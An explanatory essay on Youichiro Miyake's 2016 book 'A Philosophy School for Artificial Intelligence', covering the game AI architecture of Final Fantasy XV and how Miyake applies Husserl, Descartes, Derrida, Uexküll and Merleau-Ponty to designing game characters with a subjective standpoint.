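# Youichiro Miyake's "A Philosophy School for Artificial Intelligence" (2016) and its use of Western philosophy

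## What is the book, and what problem in game AI led to it?

*人工知能のための哲学塾*, roughly "A Philosophy School for Artificial Intelligence", is a 317-page book by the Japanese game AI developer Youichiro Miyake (三宅陽一郎), published by BNN in August 2016. Miyake looks to five European thinkers (Edmund Husserl, Jakob von Uexküll, René Descartes, Jacques Derrida and Maurice Merleau-Ponty) for help in building an artificial agent, a system that can sense its surroundings, make decisions, and act on those surroundings by itself. In Miyake's field, the agent is usually a video game character.

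The summary in the National Diet Library's catalogue opens with the questions of when artificial intelligence will begin to have a subjective world and whether an AI could have an "I". According to the summary, the book provides philosophical background rather than engineering or computer science. "Subjective" could mean that the AI has felt experience, or only that it has a standpoint from which some things show up and matter while others don't. The summary's wording fits either meaning.

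The book has several English names. The last word of the Japanese title, *juku*, means a small private school, and the event listing *Philosophy School for Artificial Intelligence, 4th Term, Neurophilosophy, Night 1* (2026), at Shibuya Bunka, keeps that meaning. Miyake's speaker profile at the Rakuten Technology Conference, *Youichiro Miyake* (2017), calls the book "Stories on Philosophy for Artificial Intelligence". The introduction to *The Potential of Eastern AI* (2023), an interview on the website of the manga and anime franchise The Ghost in the Shell, shortens the series name to "Philosophy for Artificial Intelligence".

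### The evenings behind the book

The school began in 2015 as a series of evening lectures by Miyake on Western philosophy, and the 2016 book grew out of them. Further series followed on Eastern philosophy in 2017 and on future society in 2018, each with its own book. The school is organised by IGDA Japan, the Japanese chapter of the International Game Developers Association, where Miyake chairs the specialist group on game AI. He planned the school with Inukai (犬飼博士), a game director and e-sports producer.

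An evening consists of a lecture by Miyake and then a workshop in which the audience works with ideas from the lecture. The timetable Shibuya Bunka printed for January 2026, when a fourth term began, lists a 45-minute lecture, a break, 40 minutes of group work, and 15 minutes for the groups to present their results. The 2015 evenings may have followed a different schedule. But the school was already treated as something to take part in by 2018, when the Eastern volume, *人工知能のための哲学塾 東洋哲学篇*, opened with a piece by Inukai on how to "play" it.

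Miyake listed the nights of all three series in slides for a University of Tokyo symposium, which he posted under the name miyayou as *人工知能の足場として哲学はいかに機能するか* (2022) ("How does philosophy work as a foothold for artificial intelligence?"). The Western series ran like this:

1. Husserl's phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience
2. Uexküll and the Umwelt, the world as it exists for one kind of animal
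3. Descartes and mechanism
4. Derrida, *différance* (meaning as something that arises through difference and delay) and sensation
5. Merleau-Ponty and the theory of perception

Descartes was born more than two centuries before the other thinkers, but he comes in the middle of the book, after a phenomenologist and a biologist, because the book isn't a history of philosophy. In the same slides, Miyake looks back on the philosophical series and describes its aim as using human inner life as a guide to the inner life of an AI, and to making one.

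The slides also give every series a "night zero", an overview before the first night. For the 2016 book, this overview was probably a lecture that did not become a chapter. The library catalogue's contents note for that book begins with Husserl, while the note for the Eastern volume begins with the overview, and the Eastern volume's fuller table of contents prints "night zero" as a heading. Some of the lecture's material may well have gone into the 2016 book's introduction.

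Miyake studied mathematics at Kyoto University, took a master's course in physics at Osaka University, and went on to doctoral studies in engineering at the University of Tokyo before entering the games industry in 2004. By the time the book came out, he was lead AI researcher at Square Enix, the company behind the Final Fantasy series. His Rakuten Technology Conference profile also credits him as lead AI architect of *Final Fantasy XV*. That game best shows the kind of problem he was working on.

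### From scripts to agents

"Game AI" here means the software inside a game that runs its characters and manages the course of play. Programs that play chess, shogi or Go are more famous, but they play from outside the game, in place of a human player. Miyake draws this distinction in his teaching slides *ゲームと人工知能* (2026) ("Games and artificial intelligence"). He notes that universities mostly study the outside kind while industry develops the inside kind, since academics rarely get to produce a whole game.

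The inside kind was simple for a long time. Miyake told its history in a talk to a Tokyo "consciousness club" in February 2017, half a year after the book, and the technology site Synced reported the talk in *Awareness and Consciousness of Game Character in Digital Game World*. On Nintendo's home consoles of 1983 and 1990, designers wrote a script for each character, and the character performed it much as an actor would. A script might have the character walk to the edge of the platform, turn round, and throw something whenever the player comes close. This works as long as the designer can foresee every situation the character will get into, which is more or less possible on a flat screen with a few platforms.

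Miyake puts the turning point at the PlayStation in 1994, with its three-dimensional objects and terrain. When an enemy has to cross open country to reach the player, the player may be up a slope, behind a rock or inside a hut with a companion blocking the door, and nobody can script every combination. The character itself has to take in the scene, decide what to do and move, all in real time. In Rakuten Today's *How AI fulfills gamers' 'fantasy'*, an interview after the Rakuten conference, Miyake compared such characters to self-driving cars, which also have to recognise a changing environment and respond to it at once.

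Game developers borrowed a design for this from robotics, called the agent architecture. In the abstract of the 2017 talk, Miyake divides it into modules for recognition, decision and motion, plus a memory. His 2022 slides show the same loop with the body added, as sensors for input and effectors (the parts that act on the world) for output. For a wolf hunting the player, one trip round the loop goes as follows.

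1. Sensing. The wolf's sensors pick up a moving shape in front of it and a noise to one side. In a game this step is a little odd, because the computer already holds the exact position of everything. A game sensor is a piece of code that settles how much of that information the character gets.
2. Recognition. The recognition module turns the raw signals into knowledge the wolf can use: the shape is the player, forty paces off, half hidden by a rock.
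3. Decision. A decision module works from that knowledge and picks a course of action, say circling round the rock instead of charging. The 2022 diagram has several decision modules side by side.
4. Movement. The motion module breaks "circle round" down into a direction, a gait and a series of movements that a wolf's body can perform.
5. Acting. The body carries them out, and the scene changes. The player notices the wolf and runs, so the sensors pick up something different on the next trip.

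Memory runs alongside these modules and stores the information passing between them. Without it, the wolf would give up the hunt whenever the player stepped out of sight. Miyake's abstract compares the process to "a chemistry of information", since the incoming signal keeps changing form until it becomes a movement.

Two features of the loop matter for the philosophy. First, it runs through the environment, so the activity Miyake calls the character's mind is partly outside the character. In the talk, he defined intelligence in games as perceiving feedback from the environment through a body and controlling movement in response. Second, he says in the abstract that a character has to perceive its own body and mind as well as its surroundings. He traces work on such models in games back to the Synthetic Characters group at the MIT Media Lab, around 2000.

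The loop is also rather empty. It calls for a recognition module but doesn't specify what a wolf should recognise, or in what terms. The wolf might recognise a rock as a rock, as cover, or just as an obstacle.

### How Final Fantasy XV divides the work

*Final Fantasy XV* divides its AI into three systems. The agent loop belongs mainly to the character AI, while a meta-AI monitors the whole game and a navigation AI deals with space.

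The meta-AI exists because autonomous characters get in each other's way. If each companion decides separately to help the player, they may all rush over at once. Synced likens the meta-AI to a commander that coordinates the characters from above, gathers them for story events, and manages positions on the map and the balance of the game. In an example from the talk, the meta-AI controls pacing by moving through four phases: a build-up, a sustained peak, a fade and a period of rest. It changes phase based on factors such as the number of enemies killed, the player's location and the time elapsed. Each phase sets how many enemies appear and how often. To the player, enemies seem to come in waves that roughly suit their skill.

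The character AI makes decisions for individual characters. Miyake counts seven common ways to program these decisions, based on rules, states, behaviours, goals, tasks, utility (scoring the options and taking the best) and simulation. *Final Fantasy XV* combines two of them.

One is the state machine, in which the programmer lists the states a character can be in, such as resting, travelling or fighting, and writes rules for switching between them. The character is always in exactly one state, which makes its overall behaviour easy to follow. But the number of possible switches grows quickly. With *n* states there are up to *n*(*n* − 1), so ten states allow 90 and thirty allow 870, and someone has to decide which should happen and when.

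A behaviour tree avoids most of that bookkeeping. It is a branching diagram that the program reads from the top down. At each fork, the program tests conditions or follows an order of priority to reach a concrete action at the tip of a branch. The programmer can add a behaviour by putting a new branch in the right place, without connecting it to every other behaviour. But in a large tree, it is hard to see what the character is doing overall.

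In the mixed design, the state machine handles the broad changes and a behaviour tree controls what the character does within a state. In Synced's example, a character that has entered a fight can move via set locations, lead the player, attack, or wait on standby. Square Enix built its own tool for this, the AI Graph, in which developers group the diagram's nodes into "trays" and stack them in layers. The benefit is largely practical, since a level designer, who lays out the places and events, can put a character into a general mode and leave the details to the AI.

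The navigation AI determines where a character should go. Its Point Query System scatters candidate points around a place of interest, filters out the unsuitable ones and picks the best of the rest. For the wolf, that could mean dropping every point in plain view of the player and choosing the nearest one left. A steering system then handles the movement, looking ahead, following a target and avoiding obstacles. Miyake later widens the idea in slides for a Japanese government study group, *エージェントベースト・ソサエティ* (2026) ("Agent-based society"). There he calls this part "spatial AI", and it prepares terrain data for both the other systems, which send it queries.

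Synced's analyst was surprised by how simple the rules were and how little learning the system involved. People had written the phases, states and trees in advance. The characters' independence is also limited because the meta-AI can overrule them for the sake of the story. These are not faults in a commercial game, where a companion that wandered off for its own reasons would be a nuisance, but they mean that the designers decided what matters to the wolf. *Final Fantasy XV* also shows that a studio can build characters that sense, decide and move without first settling what a mind is.

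### Why Miyake turned to philosophy

The engineering problem alone doesn't fully explain the book, because Miyake wanted more than characters that work. He told Rakuten Today that he went into games because he hoped to make "whole" AIs rather than develop algorithms, and thought games were the best place to do it. He wanted to create artificial life, "something with a body and a mind", that acts in real time and reacts to its environment. Eventually he would like characters to be self-conscious and to understand human players just by watching how they play. That is a much bigger ambition than getting a wolf to find its way round a rock, and it is closer to the stronger sense of "subjective", though Miyake doesn't say in the interview whether a self-conscious character would feel anything.

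Someone can improve an algorithm without defining "intelligence" by measuring whether the program gets better, but making a whole living thing requires some idea of what would count as having made one. For Miyake, this raises three questions: "What is intelligence? What is life? What does it mean to live?" He named Descartes and Husserl as thinkers close to his work. In the same conversation, he said that game developers are making intelligence itself and that "intelligence is life."

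## What does the book take from Descartes, Husserl and Derrida about the self?

Miyake uses Descartes mainly to explain how engineers usually build an AI, and Husserl and Derrida to explain what he thinks such an AI lacks. The lectures put Husserl before Descartes, but historical order is easier to follow because Husserl reworked Descartes's argument and Derrida then attacked Husserl's. The models described here come from slides Miyake made in 2019 and 2022, after the lectures on Eastern philosophy, so the versions in the 2016 book may be simpler.

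### Descartes and the AI built from parts

In the *Meditations* of 1641, Descartes looks for something he cannot doubt by setting aside anything that might be false. His senses have misled him before, he could be dreaming, and some powerful deceiver might be tricking him even about arithmetic. But he can't doubt that he is doubting. Doubting is a kind of thinking, and whatever thinks must exist, so he exists, at least as a thing that thinks. Philosophers call this argument the *cogito*, Latin for "I think". The philosopher Arthur Holmes, in a lecture available in Chinese as *笛卡尔的沉思录 1* (2026), stresses that the rest of the *Meditations* follows in one chain of deduction. Descartes argues that God exists, concludes that human reason is reliable because God doesn't deceive, and then works out what he can know about material things.

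Descartes defines matter as whatever has length, breadth and depth, and *デカルトにおける物体の概念* (Ueno, 上野修, 1982) starts from this definition. For him, an animal is a machine made of such matter. *デカルトにおける「魂」と「身体」* (Mikami, 三上航志, 2020) quotes the *Discourse on Method* (1637), where Descartes says that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey, we would have no way to tell it from the real animal. In a line from the *Meditations*, quoted in the forum post *Descartes 17th century turing test*, he wonders whether the hats and coats passing under his window might cover automatic machines.

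But he thought people could still tell a machine in human shape from a real person, for two reasons. The machine could not arrange words to answer whatever someone said to it, and it would fail at some tasks however well it did others, because it would need a special arrangement of parts for every kind of action. Morioka (2023), in *Descartes and Artificial Intelligence*, counts this passage of the *Discourse* among the earliest philosophical discussions of AI. Chatbots now pass the language test easily. Game designers had the problem of special arrangements with scripts, which cover only the situations the designers foresaw. Computer scientists encountered a version of it in the 1960s and called it the frame problem.

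In his 2022 slides, Miyake uses "Cartesian construction" to mean collecting elements and stacking them up until they work together as an intelligence. He also calls this making AI by addition. He contrasts it with "Bergsonian subtraction", named after the French philosopher Henri Bergson, in which the builder digs an intelligence out of a sea of chaos. This contrast belongs to Miyake's later division between Western and Eastern AI, so it is not evidence of what the 2016 book argues. However, the title of the book's third night already linked Descartes with mechanism.

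The link is easiest to see in symbolic AI, which applies logic to stored statements. Miyake sketches its history in slides he posted as miyayou (2019), *Mindfulness and AI*. Programs of the 1960s chained inferences, such as "if A then B, and if B then C, so if A then C". In the 1980s, engineers collected large numbers of rules and hoped that enough knowledge combined with inference would produce intelligence. Miyake thinks they never had enough knowledge, and that the inference worked only for specialised functions.

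This is a fair account of Descartes's method, but it nearly reverses his view of the mind. In the *Discourse*, he recommends dividing each difficulty into parts, starting with the simplest and working up step by step. But he thought that minds, unlike bodies, have no parts, so no assembly of components could become a thinking thing. He also held that mind and body, though distinct, form a real union in a human being, as Mori (森匡史, 1975) explains in *デカルトの心身問題*. An engineer who expects a mind to come out of well-arranged modules is closer to later materialists, who kept Descartes's view of the body as a machine but rejected his belief in an immaterial soul.

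In *第一回WEB国際会議*, a talk at an online philosophy conference, Kambouchner (カンブシュネル, 2011) calls it a "myth" that rationality took a new form with Descartes and then gradually spread across the whole world. Miyake relies on something like this story when he uses Descartes to represent Western engineering, so "Cartesian" works better here as a name for an engineering style than as a claim about who started it.

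Miyake can still use the gap between the two halves of Descartes's philosophy, the *cogito* and mechanism. The *cogito* works only in the first person, because each person has to carry it out for themselves, while mechanism describes things entirely from outside. A programmer could make the wolf from the agent loop print "I think, therefore I am" with one line of code, but its sensors, recognition module and decision modules would work as before, and none of them would be the wolf's point of view.

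### Husserl and directed experience

Husserl wanted to keep Descartes's first-person starting point without the split that followed. Stenger (シュテンガー, 2011) describes Husserl as indebted to the modern idea of knowledge that began with Descartes and determined to give it a new foundation.

Husserl's central idea is that nobody can study objects properly while ignoring the experiences in which they appear. The German phenomenologist Klaus Held explains it in *フッサール現象学入門* ("Introduction to Husserl's Phenomenology"), which he first wrote in the 1980s to accompany a selection of Husserl's texts. Suppose I say that Italy is too hot in August, or that Pythagoras's theorem is provable. I may be right about both, but to find out I have to go to Italy in August and work through the proof. Each kind of object can be experienced directly only in its own way, so I can't check a theorem by sensation. The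 idea came to Husserl around 1898, and he later wrote that working it out had dominated his life.

Experiences are always *of* something. I see a house, want a drink or remember a journey. Husserl calls this directedness intentionality, and it includes expectations about what is out of view. Someone standing in the street sees only the front of a house, but sees it as a house with a back they could walk round to. They would be surprised to find no back, as on a film set, because they already expected one as part of seeing the house.

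To study this, Husserl needs to stop people looking straight through their experience to the things. Ordinarily we take it for granted that the world is simply there, a stance he calls the natural attitude. The epoché suspends that belief. The reduction then leads attention back from the things to the consciousness they appear to. Miyake's 2022 slides set these steps beside Descartes's in three pairs:

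| | Descartes's *cogito* (17th century) | Husserl's reduction (20th century) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening step | Doubt | Epoché |
| Where it leads | Reduction to the self | Reduction to "transcendent subjectivity" |
| The world | The world through thought | The lived world of the natural attitude |

Pairing Descartes's doubt with Husserl's epoché is sound, provided the difference between them is kept clear. If Descartes doubts a rock, he treats it as possibly unreal until he can prove otherwise. Husserl sets aside the question of whether the rock exists, without doubting or denying it, and asks how it appears, for example from a particular angle, partly in shadow, and as something solid.

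Descartes's and Husserl's accounts of the self also differ more than the table suggests. Descartes ends up with a thinking *thing* that has survived the doubt, and he tries to infer everything else from it. In the *Cartesian Meditations* (1931), Husserl objects that this makes the self the last remaining piece of the world. For Husserl, "transcendental" subjectivity is what the world appears *to*. Miyake's slide uses 超越的 ("transcendent") where Held's Japanese translator uses 超越論的 ("transcendental"). In Husserl's vocabulary, a rock is transcendent because it lies beyond consciousness, so the slide's wording, probably a slip, means almost the opposite of what Miyake needs.

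The last pair is harder to interpret because the slide lists the terms without explanation. Descartes recovers the world by reasoning, which fits "the world through thought". But Husserl starts from the natural attitude and suspends it, so the natural attitude can't be the result of the reduction. Miyake has Husserl right if he means that the everyday world stays in full view after the epoché, now as something to examine.

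This idea has a practical use for designers. A game character may work from a list of facts. In the lecture slides Miyake posted as miyayou (2019), *デジハリ講義 第7回「人工知能と哲学」*, one of his sample entries is roughly that this is a rock, that nobody can move it, and that there is a place to hide beside it. The list can grow forever, and nothing in it settles which entry matters now. Starting from what the character is directed at partly settles this. A wolf hunting the player has "the player, behind that rock" as its object. The rock matters because it hides the player, and most other facts about the scene never come up.

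It also lets the character be wrong. The game stores the player's exact position, but the wolf can keep hunting a player who has already slipped away, then revise its view when it reaches the rock and finds nobody. Game developers already use a modest version of this when they make enemies search the player's last known position. They developed that technique without Husserl, so the philosophy is more useful for understanding why it works and how far one might extend it.

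Miyake extends it with a layered memory. In the 2022 slides, information from the world enters at the bottom as physical signals and becomes more abstract as it rises, with an image of the object on each layer and decision-making at several levels. For the wolf, the lowest layer might hold a moving patch, the next an animal-sized thing, and the top one the player making for the gate. It could flinch at the patch and plan around the player at the same time. Miyake writes that this flow of information creates a flow of intentionality. (The diagram also has the word "Reduction", apparently for the way back down, where a decision turns into concrete movements. It has nothing to do with Husserl's reduction.)

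Husserl would have objected to the images, since he argued repeatedly that a person who sees a tree sees the tree itself, not a picture of it in their head. Directedness also differs from receiving a signal, since I can look for keys that aren't there. Miyake could answer that the wolf never looks at its stored images and only uses them to deal with the player. That is a reasonable way for an engineer to use the word "intentionality", but it makes intentionality a matter of how the system is organised. Zahavi (2017), in *Phenomenology of consciousness I*, lists intentionality separately from "what-it-is-like" experience among the problems of consciousness. Even if the layered memory gave a character intentionality, it would still be an open question whether the character felt anything.

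### Can a description of consciousness help anyone build one?

Husserl's reduction describes a consciousness that already exists, since whoever performs it attends to experiences they already have. A program with no experiences has nothing to attend to, so the reduction can't give it any. The epoché makes this problem worse by setting aside the question of how brains or bodies cause experience, which anyone trying to build a consciousness needs to answer.

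Yang (楊穎茜, 2023), in *人工智慧是否「具有思想」？* ("Does artificial intelligence 'have thoughts'?"), draws a stricter conclusion from Husserl. Yang accepts that AI can think and hold systematic knowledge, but argues that *having* thoughts requires a network of motivations that grows out of perceptual experience. Such experience belongs to a living body and is open to the world and other people. On this view, AI differs from humans at a level well below language and calculation, in how consciousness keeps forming itself, so a better decision module wouldn't close the gap.

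Miyake's best reply is to treat Husserl's description as a specification, which sets out what a system must do but leaves open how to build it. Husserl's descriptions are often detailed enough for this. For instance, someone hearing a melody still holds on to the notes that have just passed, *as* just past, and already expects the next one. A designer can check whether a character does anything comparable or merely has a log of old events and a list of predictions. Husserl's later work also helps, because it examines how experience builds up over time as well as what the finished experience is like.

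The reply fits the way Miyake reads philosophy. In *Mindfulness and AI*, he asks whether one could implement the process by which recognition arises from the deepest layer of the mind, and he connects that process with intentionality. The example belongs to his Eastern material, since the deep layer comes from Buddhist philosophy, but it shows that he treats a description of the mind as something a programmer might try to copy.

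I think the reply works for subjectivity in the organising sense, because a designer can test whether a character has a standpoint, expectations and surprises. It doesn't work for felt experience, because two systems could meet the same specification while only one of them felt anything. Yang would add that a game character has no living body to feel with.

### Derrida and the self that describes itself

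Husserl believed that people don't need to tell themselves anything in silent thought, because they are already present to their own experience as it happens. Derrida attacked this view in *Speech and Phenomena* (1967), using Husserl's own account of time. On that account, the present always includes some awareness of what has just passed and some anticipation of what is coming, so Derrida argued that there is no instant at which a person is simply present to themselves.

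Derrida's word for the general pattern is *différance*, from the French verb *différer*, which means both "to differ" and "to defer". A word gets its meaning from its differences from other words, and its meaning in a sentence depends partly on words still to come, so the meaning is never all present at once. The odd spelling is part of the point, because *différance* sounds exactly like the ordinary *différence* and the change is noticeable only in writing. In a passage from his 1968 lecture on the term, quoted in reading notes on the site Scrapbox, Derrida compares it to a bundle of threads that cross and can separate again, so a one-line definition is unlikely to capture it.

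Miyake turns this into a process that runs step by step. Both 2019 slide decks and the 2022 slides have the same diagram, under the heading that making a consciousness means having it talk about itself. *S* is the state of the self at a given moment, and *logos*, Greek for "word" or "reason", is what the self puts into words. The most natural reading of the labels gives this sequence:

logos(*k*−2) → *S*(*k*−1) → logos(*k*−1) → *S*(*k*) → logos(*k*) → *S*(*k*+1)

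Miyake marks "cracks" between the states and the words. Speaking takes the self away from its current state, which he labels deviation or *différance*. Integration then pulls it back together. With the wolf, two steps might go like this:

1. At *k*−1, the wolf is hungry, has a sore leg and has half noticed a second figure near the player. It describes itself as "hunting the player". The description leaves out the leg and the second figure, and it adds something too, because the wolf now has a declared aim. The next state, *S*(*k*), has to combine that aim with everything the words missed.
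2. At *k*, the wolf is hunting, but the leg and the second figure now count against a charge. It describes itself as "waiting for the player to be alone". That is a better description of the wolf a moment ago, but it also turns hesitation into a plan. *S*(*k*+1) takes in the plan along with whatever has changed in the meantime, and the wolf will need to describe itself again.

In Miyake's account, the self never fully matches its description of itself, and he wants this gap to remain. He calls intelligence a system of *différance*, difference, integration and repetition. A perfect self-description would leave nothing to integrate, so this kind of intelligence would stop working.

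The idea that speaking helps form the self, rather than just reporting on a self that is already whole, is close to Derrida. Repetition also has a role in Derrida's work, since he held that a sign must be repeatable in new settings to be a sign at all. He called this property iterability, and it is the subject of Ogawa (2015), *On Derrida's Iterability*.

Integration is Miyake's own addition. Derrida distrusted philosophies that absorb every difference into a larger unity, and a step called "pulling back" looks like it does this. Miyake softens the conflict by having each integration open a new difference, so the self never reaches a final unity. A harder problem is that a computer holds *S*(*k*) in memory as a complete record at every tick, with nothing deferred. Miyake could say that the record's *meaning* is still open, because whether the wolf was hunting or only following depends partly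 on what it does next. That seems right, but then the *différance* lies in someone's interpretation of the wolf, unless the wolf itself uses its later states to reinterpret its earlier ones.

In the January 2019 slides, Miyake presents *V* = *W*₀*V*₀ + *W*₁*V*₁ + *W*₂*V*₂ + *W*₃*V*₃ as the simplest case of an intelligence with some width in time. Suppose the *V*s on the right are a game wolf's alarm at the present moment and the three before it, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A noise that raises the alarm from 0 to 1 for one moment gives a combined value of 0.4, then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, before it returns to zero. The wolf stays uneasy for a while after the noise, which is useful in a game and gives its present some width in time. But an ordinary smoothing filter does the same thing, and the calculation doesn't involve the wolf describing itself.

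## What does it take from Uexküll and Merleau-Ponty about world and body?

A smoothing filter can keep a wolf uneasy after a noise, but somebody still has to decide which noises should alarm it. Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), a Baltic German biologist, suggests starting from what the animal's body can sense and do. Merleau-Ponty gives reasons to think a body is more than a set of sensors and limbs.

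Miyake's slides from 2019 and 2022 label the diagram of Uexküll's circle "philosophy school, session 2", so it very probably belongs to the 2016 book. Several other models are documented only in the later slides.

### The tick and its three cues

Kant argued that the human mind shapes the world people experience. As Hayanagi (葉柳朝佳音, 2024) explains in *ユクスキュル『理論生物学』における主体の概念について*, Uexküll wanted to extend this idea by studying the role of the body, especially the sense organs and central nervous system, and how other animals relate to their objects. Each kind of animal then has its own Umwelt, which differs from the physical surroundings an outside observer would describe.

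His best-known example is a tick, described by Uexküll in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, which first came out in German in 1934. A female tick, blind and deaf, waits on a twig for a mammal to pass underneath. Three cues then guide her, and each belongs to a loop that Uexküll calls a functional circle:

1. **Smell.** The mammal's skin gives off butyric acid. The tick smells it, lets go of the twig and drops. Landing in the animal's hair produces a sensation of touch, which replaces the smell as the active cue.
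2. **Touch.** The feel of hair sets her running about. When she reaches a bare patch of skin, its warmth replaces the touch cue.
3. **Warmth.** She bores into the skin and drinks. Afterwards she falls off, lays her eggs and dies, so she needs no further cue.

If the tick lands on something cold, she has missed the mammal and has to climb back up. The mammal also has a colour, a shape and a voice, but none of these exist for the tick.

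Even blood is missing from the tick's world. Experimenters gave ticks other liquids behind a membrane, and the ticks drank whatever was at the right temperature. The tick responds only to warmth, which usually leads her to blood, so an observer would mistakenly say that she is looking for blood. A game designer can make the same mistake by giving a character the designer's own concept of an object when a simpler cue would produce the behaviour.

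### From the circle to a game character

The parts of the functional circle fit the agent architecture closely:

| Part of the circle | For the tick | For a game character |
|---|---|---|
| Object, as a source of cues | Skin that smells of butyric acid | Properties the sensors can read |
| Receptor | Organ that turns the smell into nervous excitation | Sensor code that passes on some of the game's data |
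| Inner world | Nerves that sort excitations and trigger muscles | Recognition, memory and decision modules |
| Effector | Legs that let go | Motion module and animated body |
| Object, as something acted on | Hair she lands in | Properties that the character's action can change |

The object appears in the table twice because it links the end of the circle to the beginning. In nature, the animal that smells of butyric acid also has hair and warm skin, so one cue reliably leads to the next. In a game, such properties go together only if someone programs the connection; otherwise, a crate can smell of meat without containing any.

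The tick's inner world is very simple, but for higher animals Uexküll added the *Gegenwelt*, or "counter-world". Miyake's 2019 slides quote Uexküll's explanation, from a 1921 book, that an image built in the central nervous system comes between stimuli and the nerves that control movement. The animal flees from its image of an enemy, not from the stimuli the enemy sends out. The wolf that keeps hunting a player who has slipped away works from such an image.

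Nakashima used Uexküll in Japanese AI research three years before Miyake's lectures. In *Embodiment of an Agent as the Umwelt*, Nakashima (2012) argued that intelligence arises from the interaction between an agent and its environment, and that this interaction is itself the Umwelt. Nakashima also objected to separating the agent from the environment. Miyake's diagrams keep that separation, which makes them easier to program from.

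### Functional circle, affordance and knowledge representation

The American psychologist J. J. Gibson approached the same subject through human perception. An affordance is what the environment offers an animal, whether good or bad, such as support from a floor or a fall from a cliff edge. It depends on the animal as well as the environment, since a pond's surface supports an insect but not a person.

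In 2019, Miyake put an equals sign between "functional circle" and "affordance" and asked why there were two names for the same thing. His 2022 slides add a third term, knowledge representation, which is the form in which a program stores facts about its world:

| | Starts from | Field | Level | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional circle | Living things | Biology | Primitive | Physiology, anatomy and ecology |
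| Affordance | Humans | Psychology | Recognition | Ecological psychology |
| Knowledge representation | AI | Artificial intelligence | Intelligence | Engineering |

The three-way comparison is documented only in the 2022 slides, but the 2019 deck comes close to it. The deck's sample data for a lever includes a position, an action ("can be pulled") that Miyake labels an affordance, and a rule that pulling the lever opens the door. The data for a car includes a position, a top speed of 80 km/h and the fact that it can be driven. With entries like these, a character doesn't need to infer a lever's purpose from its shape.

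The equals signs are too strong. A functional circle is a process, with a cue, an act and a change that ends the cue. An affordance can exist without anyone using it, and Gibson held that it stays the same when the observer's needs change. Uexküll thought the animal's condition mattered a great deal. He describes a hermit crab that treats a sea anemone as protection to put on its shell, as a home to crawl into if it has lost the shell, or as food if it is starving. Gibson could say that the anemone always offers all three. Uexküll's version is more useful for a program that has to choose one action now.

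Knowledge representation also differs from affordance in that it puts a description inside the agent. Gibson thought animals directly pick up what their surroundings offer. Takahashi (高橋綾), in *環境に＜応答＞する身体* (2001), similarly denies that an animal's brain collects and interprets stimuli to construct a representation of the world. For both of them, a table of objects would be the wrong model of how animals perceive, even if it worked well in a game.

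The car entry also doesn't specify which characters can drive. A guard can drive a car but a wolf can't, so "can be driven" is an affordance only for some characters. The three ideas fit together better if the entry records an affordance for a particular kind of body, and the functional circle is what happens when a character acts on that affordance.

### What Merleau-Ponty adds

Uexküll explains how a species' body limits its world, while Merleau-Ponty asks what it is like to *be* a body, with a posture and something to do. People see a tree, not patches of green, and Philosophy Talk's *Merleau-Ponty and Perception* (2026) sums up his view that the body senses what is useful or dangerous before reasoning begins. In a passage that 東昌紀 (1995) quotes in *身体経験と自己意識*, Merleau-Ponty says that he *is* his body, rather than being in front of it or even just in it.

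Merleau-Ponty begins his argument with space. Université Paris 1's *Le corps chez Maurice Merleau-Ponty* reproduces his example of an arm resting on a table, which he would never think of as being beside the ashtray in the way the ashtray is beside the telephone. The parts of his body belong to one another and aren't merely laid out side by side. Charles University's *Fenomenologie vnímání, III. Prostorovost vlastního těla a motorika* (2018) connects this with his idea of the body schema, in which people experience their own body as a stance towards some actual or possible task.

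Merleau-Ponty supports this with the case of Schneider, a patient with a brain injury. Schneider could quickly reach the spot where a mosquito had bitten him, but he couldn't point to a part of his body on request with his eyes closed. If knowing the location of a body part were a single piece of information, he should have been able to do both or neither. Other explanations are possible, since the injury affected his vision and much else, but the case makes it plausible that knowing a place in order to act on it differs from knowing it as a position.

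A simulated body usually starts with the knowledge Schneider lacked, since the game has exact coordinates for every joint of the wolf's skeleton. To act, the wolf needs something closer to "I can reach that" or "that gap is too narrow for me". These facts depend on its present condition as well as its species. A wolf with a sore leg, for example, can't jump a wall that a healthy wolf can. For a designer, this dependence on present condition is the main thing Merleau-Ponty adds to Uexküll.

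Miyake also wants a character to perceive its own body, and his 2019 slides propose a mechanism for this, which comes from neuroscience and not from Merleau-Ponty himself:

1. The intelligence sends a command to the body, such as "step left".
2. A copy of the command goes to an internal image of the body, which predicts the movement.
3. Signals come back from the body about what actually happened.
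4. If they match the prediction, the character can treat the movement as its own. If they don't, something else may have moved it.

Someone who reaches for a coffee cup senses both that the arm is theirs and that they are moving it. If someone else bumps the arm, it is still theirs, but they didn't cause the movement. A wolf with this mechanism could tell a shove from its own step and turn towards whoever shoved it. It could then distinguish itself from other things, though only in the organising sense.

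The internal image may not amount to a body schema either. Sakakura (2021), in *What is the body schema?*, describes the schema as a first-person ability that creates a space centred on the agent, and contrasts it with a third-person image of the body. A stored skeleton is a third-person image, even if the program updates it sixty times a second. A designer could get closer to a body schema by having the decision modules work with relations like "within reach" and "on my left" instead of map coordinates.

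In his late writings, Merleau-Ponty adds that an eye that sees can also be seen, and a hand that touches can also be touched. Miyake quotes this passage too, and it applies directly to games. A guard who leans out from behind a wall to look for the player should become visible to the player. If the guard's sensor works like a free-floating camera, he can look without exposing himself.

These ideas about world and body don't require an animal's shape. *Final Fantasy 15's AI is secretly a grand philosophy experiment* (2019), an article based on an interview with Miyake, mentions the game *Observation*, in which the player is a space-station AI spread across security cameras, displays and drones. The article describes this AI as struggling to feel at home in this form. In Merleau-Ponty's terms, the difficulty would be getting the cameras and drones to work as parts of one body.

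### The layered model and the body–object loop

The layered memory from the discussion of Husserl, with its patch, animal and player, also draws on Uexküll. *A Multilayered Model for Artificial Intelligence of Game Characters as Agent Architecture* (Miyake, 2016) cites his *Foray*, so Miyake had connected a layered model with Uexküll's biology by the year of the book. The 2019 and 2022 slides label the object's image on the lowest layer "Umwelt".

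In that version, the bottom layer ties a few physical cues closely to movements, rather like the tick. Another 2022 diagram runs from "ecological reflex (= Umwelt)" to logical thought, with reflexes of the body, the primitive parts of the brain and the unconscious in between. A guard who hears a crash might duck first, then turn his head, and only later wonder who knocked something over. Miyake also labels one version of the layers with "neural network" and "symbolism", presumably meaning that learned networks suit the lower layers and explicit symbols the higher ones.

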